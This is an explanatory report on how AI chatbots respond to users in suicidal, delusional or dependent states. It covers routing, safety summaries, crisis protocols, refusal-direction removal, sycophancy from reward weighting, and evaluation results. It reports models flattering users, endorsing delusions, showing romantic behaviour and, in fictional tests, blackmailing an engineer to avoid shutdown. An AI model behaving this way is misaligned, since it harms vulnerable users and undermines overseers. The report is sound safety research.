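| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 46.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 68.8% | 98.6% |

The August default did worse than GPT-5 Thinking in every category. On the self-harm intent test, the default failed in 10.7% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 4.1%. A router that sent 90% of these cases to GPT-5 Thinking would lower the failure rate to 4.8%, and one that sent 60% would lower it to 6.7%. The real rates would probably be somewhat higher, because a router tends to miss indirect messages, which the default model is also likely to misread.

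Even if a router had sent every test case involving delusions or mania to GPT-5 Thinking, the model would have failed more than half of them. One likely reason is that a model trained to reason over written rules does best where the rules are specific, and OpenAI did not extend the self-harm section of its Model Spec to delusions and mania until late October 2025.

The most obvious argument for routing is that it saves money. Reasoning models write a lot of text that the user never needs, so running one for every recipe and spelling question would be expensive. With routing, a classifier that catches 90% of suicidal messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send only about 1% of all traffic to the reasoning model.

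A second defense is speed. Reasoning models often take several minutes to answer, and most users don't want to wait, as The Decoder observed when OpenAI cut back its general router. A long silence could be especially hard on someone who has just disclosed a suicidal thought. Users also care about style, and a model that is worse in a crisis can be more pleasant to talk to the rest of the time. That defense is weak for GPT-4o, because the agreeableness people liked was also part of the danger.

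These are good reasons not to use a reasoning model for everything, but they don't justify leaving the default model worse in a crisis. After the October retraining, the default model far outscored GPT-5 Thinking on delusions and emotional reliance and was still fast. At least on OpenAI's tests, training aimed at these situations evidently mattered more than the ability to reason before answering.

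On self-harm, however, the retrained default still failed more than twice as often as GPT-5 Thinking, which conflicts with OpenAI's claim that it performed just as well. These figures are imprecise, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same October model 93.3% for intent and 89.0% for instructions, four to five points away from the numbers above. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and Willison criticized the company for disclosing very little about what these tests contain. Still, both sets of scores are below the reasoning model's.

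The gap had not closed by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a self-harm score of 87.8% for the fast model, while OpenAI reports 95.9% for its reasoning counterpart on what appears to be the same test. If that difference is real, sending suicidal users to the reasoning model would still prevent some bad replies, and OpenAI gave up that benefit for speed. The company has not ruled out routing to safer models, which its November 2025 system card mentions as a possible response if a new default model does badly in real use.

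### Notes from earlier conversations

Better models and routers still can't respond to warning signs from earlier chats if they don't receive that information. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a partial remedy called safety summaries.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a note when one seems necessary. ChatGPT can use the note in a later chat if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it only for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create notes and how long ChatGPT should consider them. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by withholding details it would normally provide or by trying to calm the situation, so the feature combines an external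 guardrail with retraining.

With a note, the model in a new chat could also understand a private code like the Ash user's, provided that the model in the earlier chat recognized the danger. The feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not track a delusion or dependence that grew over many separate chats.

OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

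It is unclear what these percentages are relative to, because OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. The 50% could mean any of the following:

| Meaning of "improved by 50%" | Possible example | What it implies about the earlier rate of safe replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The share of safe replies grew by half | 60% to 90% | At most 67% |
| The share rose by 50 percentage points | 45% to 95% | At most 50% |
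| Unsafe replies fell by half | 90% to 95% | No limit |

OpenAI's wording, that "safe-response performance improved", fits the first meaning best. If that is what OpenAI meant, ChatGPT had been giving unsafe replies in at least a third of the long test conversations and in at least 28% of the tests across conversations. The failure rate after the improvement could be anywhere from zero to quite high. For example, a rise in the rate of safe replies from 40% to 60% is a 50% gain, but it would leave 40% of replies unsafe. OpenAI designed the tests to imitate high-risk situations, so none of these rates would apply to ordinary chats.

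The 50% figure is also weak evidence for the notes. Notes carry information between chats, but in a single conversation the model can already read what the user wrote earlier, so most of that gain probably came from retraining. The 39% figure is better evidence, though it too combines the effect of the notes with the effect of training ChatGPT to use them.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without notes in everyday chats. A harder test would be to compare replies to people who went through a crisis last week and now have an ordinary question about their medication, but OpenAI gave no results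 for them. It also did not mention in its announcement any way for users to read or correct a note.

### Labels and instructions

Safety summaries are based on the assumption that a model will respond better if it knows more about the danger. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this by giving eight language models posts by people who were suicidal or harming themselves and varying the rest of the prompt.

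Of the posts, 1,504 came from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection that other researchers had built for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X, formerly Twitter. Each model answered each post under four conditions, which combined two additions to the prompt. One was a label describing the risk. For Reddit posts, the label listed themes that a classifier based on a psychological theory of suicide had identified, such as loneliness, self-hate and feeling like a burden. For the other posts, it indicated that human annotators had found self-harm.

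The other addition was a three-level response protocol that the team developed with clinicians. At the crisis level, the model should say plainly that it is concerned, acknowledge the person's distress in a sentence or two, explain when to call emergency services, give the 988 number and encourage contact with a trusted person. It should end by asking whether the person is safe. The reply should stay under about 150 words and leave out general advice and coping exercises. At the middle level, the model asks directly about safety and may suggest one simple coping step. At the lowest level, it helps with what the person asked and doesn't raise suicide unless the post calls for it. When the prompt had no label, the model had to choose the level itself.

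GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies without information about which model or condition had produced them. It checked for refusal, which included generic sympathy and referrals that ignored what the person had written. It also answered 29 yes-or-no questions about risks, such as whether the reply missed signs of suicide, gave false information or affirmed a harmful belief. The table shows the share of replies to the Reddit posts with at least one such problem.

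| Model | Post only | With label | With protocol | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
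| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The label significantly increased risk in four of the eight models and reduced it in none. It did make models more likely to engage. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Most of the new problems were failures to respond to signs of danger.

The wording may explain part of this. The prompt with the label also instructed the model not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have led some models to avoid the subject of suicide. The labels for the Reddit posts also emphasized themes such as loneliness, so a model could have responded kindly to the loneliness without addressing the danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of telling the model about the risk.

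Results for the other two sets of posts were more mixed. Across all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the label significantly raised risk in seven and lowered it in five. The largest increase was in Gemma's replies to the posts from X, where the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Goel and colleagues found that such errors included irrelevant or unreliable support resources and unwarranted advice to escalate. The label evidently led Gemma to treat the posts as serious but not to respond to them appropriately.

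The protocol alone reduced risk significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini on the posts from X. With the protocol, even the worst model in the table did better than the best model without it. On this measure, good instructions reduced risk more than a better model did, which weakens the case for relying on routing alone.

Detection still helped once the model also had instructions. On the posts from X, 16.5% of Gemini's replies were risky with the protocol alone, about the same as without it, but adding the label reduced this to 2.1%. Gemini had probably been assigning too many of these posts to the lowest level, and the label set the level for it. Adding the label also cut Phi-4-mini's refusals on Reddit posts from 10.7% to 0.7%. A label seems to help mainly when the model can use it to choose which instructions to follow.

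### Why removing refusals was not enough

Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why some refused to engage with suicidal people. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for 255 harmful requests and 255 harmless ones, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusal.

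This direction also predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse, even though the researchers found it without using any such posts. The two models may therefore turn away a person in distress through the same internal process that makes them refuse to write malicious software.

To test whether the direction caused the refusals, the researchers removed it as the models processed sets of posts that each model had often refused. If *h* is a model's internal state and *d* is the refusal direction scaled to length one, they replaced *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which has no component along *d*. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, while removing a random direction had little effect.

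However, the replies got worse. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one problem rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama. Both models were now talking to the person, but they had become less likely to name the risk of suicide.

The protocol also reduced activity along the refusal direction, so the team tried to reverse that part of its effect. In Phi-4-mini, this raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5% but risky replies only from 2.9% to 3.7%. Most of the protocol's benefit must therefore have come from something other than suppressing refusals, presumably from telling the model what a good reply contains. In Llama, the same step did not bring refusals back, so the internal explanation is less complete for that model.

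### Using a protocol in a product

A developer could put such a protocol in the system prompt or have software insert it whenever a classifier detects a crisis. Neither would change the model's weights, so clinicians could revise the instructions in an afternoon and the developer could use them with several models. Instructions given beforehand also give the model a chance to write a suitable reply from the start, whereas the clinical rules that Lyu and colleagues tested check a finished reply.

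The very low risk scores probably overstate the benefit. The protocol tells the model to acknowledge the danger and give correct crisis resources, and several of the judge's questions check for these things. A reply that follows the protocol will pass most of those questions whether or not it would comfort anyone. Goel and colleagues caution that their measures do not show whether a person would feel supported or seek help. Most of the models were also small, and the posts were single messages to online communities, not conversations with a chatbot.

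The crisis instructions could also cause problems in long conversations. They produce a short reply that directs the person to human help and avoids counseling, which is reasonable the first time someone discloses suicidal thoughts. But if the person has already called the number and wants to keep talking, following the same six steps after every message would resemble the repeated referrals that frustrated some of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents. A protocol for real use would need instructions for later disclosures and tests on whole conversations to check whether the model follows them.

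## Retraining the model's crisis behavior

A protocol in the prompt helps only in conversations where the software inserts it. Developers retrain a model so that it responds well without the protocol. But training can also give a model a harmful tendency, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### How an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI post-trains its chat models in two stages. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and several reward signals are used to score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

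On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them toward impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

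A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training push a model toward flattery. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

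OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model's test results also generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

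By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was an external guardrail and the rollback replaced the model's weights with older ones, so neither involved new training. In its first post about the episode, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release.

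A rollback can only remove what the latest update introduced. ChatGPT's alleged replies to Adam Raine came before that update, since he died on April 11. If the Raine family's account is right, the model already had a harmful disposition, and rolling back the update could not have fixed it.

### From a definition to a new response

To retrain ChatGPT's default model for its October 2025 release, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. Outside mental health experts then reviewed the company's definitions and policies.

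In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are hovering over their house and stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It offers exercises to calm the panic, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and asks what feels most frightening. Trainers need this kind of detail because an instruction to "be supportive" could also be read as an instruction to agree with the user.

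More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with the retraining over several months. Some wrote ideal responses, which a model can learn from directly, and some rated the safety of responses from different models. OpenAI said little about how it turned their work into training examples and rewards.

Anthropic has described that step more fully, but for relationship advice rather than crises. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations, found using software, in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automated classifier rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of conversations compared with 9%.

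The team identified how people pushed back, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to create artificial conversations. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for its behavior. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Anthropic says much else changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

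The same method could work for crises, but its success depends heavily on the grader. If the copy of Claude that grades the responses has the same blind spot as the model in training, it will reward that model's mistakes.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on difficult conversations, which are typically very long and include bad replies from older models. After release, the company estimates how often the model responds badly in real conversations and revises its guides and training.

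### Safe completions

Older safety training taught models to comply fully with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. This works poorly when the user's intent is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one technical request but refused another for the same information because the second sounded more suspicious.

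The paper, from OpenAI, proposes judging the reply instead of the request. It builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason over written safety rules. The model can answer directly, give general information that stays within the rules, or decline with a short explanation and an alternative. During reinforcement learning, the reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the reply's helpfulness and *s* is its safety, each from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and underlying goals.

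Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods but no practical instructions. A grader might score four possible replies as follows.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview with some risky details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
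| Broad overview and tips for protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the scores means that helpfulness cannot make up for a truly unsafe reply, and that a bare refusal scores very low.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower. Reviewers found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

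This is good evidence for safe completions in general, but the paper doesn't list self-harm among its test topics, which are illicit behavior, erotic content, hate speech and private data. In a crisis, the method should at least discourage the model from abandoning the person with a refusal. If someone asks about means of self-harm, the model gets no reward for giving the information and only a small one for a stock refusal, so training favors a reply that withholds the information and responds to the person's distress.

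Training with safe completions does less to reduce sycophancy unless the safety rules cover it. A reply that warmly agrees with a delusion contains no forbidden information. If the rules do not mention delusions, a grader could give the reply full marks for safety and high marks for helpfulness, because it gives the user what they wanted. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5 Thinking, which still failed more than half of its hard tests on delusions and mania.

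Researchers have also tried to get similar replies without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method that steers a model's reply toward safe content by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generates the reply.

### OpenAI's results

To evaluate its October 2025 retraining, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to serious situations and compare the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. It also used automated graders to score the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area.

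| Area | Fall in responses that clinicians judged undesired, compared with GPT-4o | Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 | Automated compliance score, October GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |

Both methods showed large improvements, but their results differed on where the model improved most. In the automated grading, failures fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm, 94% for emotional reliance and 89% for psychosis and mania. Clinicians found the largest improvement in suicide and self-harm, the category that improved least in the automated grading.

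The different starting points may explain some of this, since GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 had different weaknesses. But the automated graders used the same OpenAI taxonomies that had guided the training. The model may have learned to satisfy those written definitions better than it satisfies clinicians, so the clinicians' figures are probably a more reliable measure of how much users gained.

OpenAI published only the relative change in the clinicians' ratings, as it did with its safety summaries, so a 52% fall could mean a drop from 40% to about 19% or from 10% to about 5%.

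In separate tests of whether replies broke its policies, OpenAI found smaller gains on self-harm. The scores described earlier conflict, so it is unclear whether responses to suicidal intent improved at all.

OpenAI also estimated that bad responses in real traffic had fallen by 65–80%, though it had changed other safeguards in the same period.

### What clinicians' disagreement means for training

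The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is less impressive than it may sound, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time.

If each response has a correct label and all clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, 71–77% agreement means that each clinician labels about 82–87% of responses correctly. A single clinician would then mark 13–18% of a model's responses as undesired even if the model always responded correctly.

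Such mistakes also make real improvements look smaller. If the true share of bad responses fell from 40% to 15%, clinicians who were wrong 15% of the time would report a fall from 43% to about 26%, which is a relative reduction of 41% when the real one was over 60%. This might explain some of the difference between the clinicians' results and the automated ones.

But some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion. One clinician may want the model to give a crisis number immediately, while another may want it to ask a question first. Developers then have no single correct response to train toward, but reinforcement learning still requires them to score each response. They could follow the majority, which might teach the model to respond in a way that some patients' own clinicians would reject. Or they could train only on cases where clinicians agree, but the model would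 learn least about the hardest cases.

Written rules can settle the question by choosing one approach, which makes training and testing more consistent but doesn't make the choice clinically right. The 91% score for suicide and self-harm therefore measures how often the model followed OpenAI's taxonomy, and a clinician who disagrees with the taxonomy would score the model differently.

### Anthropic's results

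In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of its Claude 4.5 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It left out Claude's usual system prompt to get a clearer view of the models' own tendencies. Anthropic trains these responses with reinforcement learning, using human feedback and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on the training.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
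| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 56% | 86% | 78% |

The models got these scores while still answering harmless requests on related topics, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of such requests.

Single-turn tests alone would have missed most of the problem. Opus 4.1 handled about 97% of the single messages well but failed in 44% of the multi-turn scenarios. The multi-turn scenarios also required more of the model. Anthropic checked whether it asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much. A model can get the first reply right by recognizing the danger and giving a helpline number, but its later replies must also address what the person says about that number.

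Anthropic thinks the newer models did better partly because they acknowledge users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. This is a reasonable explanation, but Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the crisis training. Opus 4.5 still failed in about one scenario in seven. Its 86% score can't be compared with OpenAI's 91%, because each company wrote its own test and decided what counted as a good response.

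### Models released in 2026

Both companies continued to report crisis tests in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes tests in simulated conversations where the user's messages changed in response to the model's replies. OpenAI ran the models without the product's other safeguards. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed policy in 99.1% of its messages in the mental health tests and 95.3% in those on emotional reliance. On self-harm, the figure was 85.6%, down from 97.7% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking.

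These scores are shares of individual messages, not whole conversations. If errors were independent, a model that scored 85.6% would produce ten replies without a violation only about one time in five, though real errors probably cluster. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

To estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had it write a new final reply for past conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI predicted that the share of replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, but warns that its automated labels can be imprecise for such rare behavior.

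In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains on tests in which no single message reveals a user's intent to self-harm or commit violence, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also moved more of its protections for teenagers into post-training. It trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. But the model can apply these rules only when the product knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so they still depend on an age check outside the model.

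Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card. The summary attributes the higher score to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for how the model handles its role as an AI, so it is hard to tell how much the model's behavior improved.

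In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as the previous Opus model but sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in conversations about reducing harm. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That result covered harmful requests in general, not only those about self-harm. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's responses. After an earlier release, Anthropic had also relied largely on the system prompt to deal with worse answers about suicide and self-harm.

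Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from developers including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The systems were released from May 2024 to July 2026. In August 2026, Transluce reported that newer models handled obvious crises significantly better but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as fiction or roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic, but Transluce was not testing its own product, so its evaluation is better evidence than the system cards that responses to obvious crises have improved.

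### Withdrawing GPT-4o

A company can also get rid of a harmful disposition by withdrawing the model. Everyone who used it in the app then gets a different model, including people whose distress a router would have missed.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

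On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again on February 13. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered much of what people liked about it. It did not give safety as a reason. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

The withdrawal again angered devoted users, TechRadar reported. Some were already building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets developers use its models in their own software (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). People who move to a homemade chatbot may keep the disposition they were attached to but lose ChatGPT's crisis banners, break reminders and alerts to trusted contacts. Nobody has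 published figures on how many people have made this move.

As with Character.AI's ban for minors, the loss may hurt people who relied on the chatbot for support. OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice in 2026.

OpenAI tried to make its newer models more appealing to these users. It said their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Anthropic has found a tradeoff between warmth and avoiding sycophancy, although a model can be warm without being sycophantic. It trained its small Haiku 4.5 model to push back more, which reduced sycophancy but sometimes felt excessive to users. If a company retrains its model to disagree with people in crisis, some of them may therefore switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

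## How well retraining generalizes and lasts

A retrained model can do well on crisis tests either because its disposition changed, so that it also responds well in situations that training didn't cover, or because it learned good answers to familiar cases while the rest of its behavior stayed much the same. A test that resembles the training data can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have started models in conversations that had already gone badly, tested them on topics left out of training, and compared each version with the next.

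### Continuing a conversation that has gone wrong

In most tests the model writes every reply in the conversation, so a well-trained model never has to deal with bad replies of its own. In December 2025, Anthropic used a technique called prefilling to test models without this advantage. Its researchers took real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users had shared through Claude's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of them inappropriate. The researchers gave a newer model part of each conversation as if it had written those replies itself, then graded what it wrote next.

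Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so prefilling makes it harder for them to change direction. With prefilling, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In the multi-turn tests without prefilling, Opus 4.5 had scored 86% and Opus 4.1 56%. The two tests used different conversations, so a gap of a few points means little, but the prefilled replies seem to have hurt Opus 4.1 much more than Opus 4.5. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic changed more than how Opus 4.5 answers a first message about suicide.

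*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to models from several companies. It used 589 conversation excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Each model answered the user's messages one at a time, with the original chatbot's earlier replies in the history instead of its own. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the new replies showed any of 16 behaviors linked to delusions.

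| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic, such as calling the user's ideas hugely significant | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o did far better when retested on the same conversations, without any retraining. The researchers had picked those conversations because they contained harmful replies, so even the same model would tend to look better on another attempt. The original app may also have supplied a system prompt or memories that the test left out. Comparing a new model only with the old transcripts would therefore exaggerate its progress. But GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o under the same conditions, so that improvement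 is probably real.

Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave delusional replies about half the time, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Models also did worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

These figures are approximate because the judging method had matched human labels only 78% of the time, and 18 people can't represent everyone who develops delusions while using a chatbot. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

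### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic also ran a prefill test for sycophancy, with much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and the small Haiku 4.5, 37%.

These rates are not comparable with the 91% for suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with bad replies, and some may have had nothing to correct. But if the models continued the same conversations and the grading was accurate, Haiku's score of 37% means that at least 37% of the conversations needed correcting. Opus 4.5 would then have corrected at most 27% of those, so the choice of conversations would explain only part of the difference.

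Opus 4.5 had done very well in simulated conversations that started from scratch, in which one Claude model played out a scenario over dozens of exchanges and another model graded the transcript. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Opus 4.5 had apparently learned not to start flattering people, but it was much less able to stop once a conversation already contained flattery.

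Anthropic thinks the prefill results reflect a tradeoff between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more but reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. If so, the 10% partly reflects a choice about Claude's character rather than a failure of the training.

Some outside evidence supports this explanation. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic. In Moore and colleagues' own tests, Haiku 4.5 showed relational behaviors in 13.6% of replies, compared with 27.0% for the larger, newer Opus 4.7. This difference fits with Haiku's training, although the two models differ in many other ways.

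The tradeoff is probably harder to manage for delusions and dependence than for suicidal thoughts. When a user says they want to die, the model has a clear reason to change course and well-known things to say next. A user who has spent weeks explaining a cosmic discovery gives no such signal and may feel betrayed by any disagreement.

### Training on reasons

Developers can't train a model on every crisis a user might describe, so they need it to generalize from the examples they have. The most detailed evidence on how to achieve this comes from work on a different problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from taking unethical actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

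The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, all showing the assistant behaving well. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then wrote new answers to the same kind of situation, with the assistant also discussing its ethical reasons. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text cut it to about 1%.

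In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. These examples were much less like the tests, in which the AI itself had to decide what to do, but they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehavior.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing each example, Claude rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude's behavior. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

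Training a model on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because it can raise the score without improving behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The same could happen with crisis tests if a company trains its model on conversations very similar to those it uses for grading.

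Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found more evidence that explanations affect what a model learns. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The same good crisis replies might therefore teach one model to care about the user's safety and another merely to mention a hotline.

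Anthropic's work on relationship advice is closer to mental health crises. Its new training scenarios covered only relationships, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were less sycophantic across personal guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

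Other changes between the versions may explain the improvement. It is also unclear how much Claude improved on spirituality, the topic where it had been sycophantic most often, in 38% of conversations. Anthropic had chosen to focus on relationships because they produced more sycophantic conversations in total, but spirituality is probably closer to the delusions of grand significance in Moore and colleagues' transcripts.

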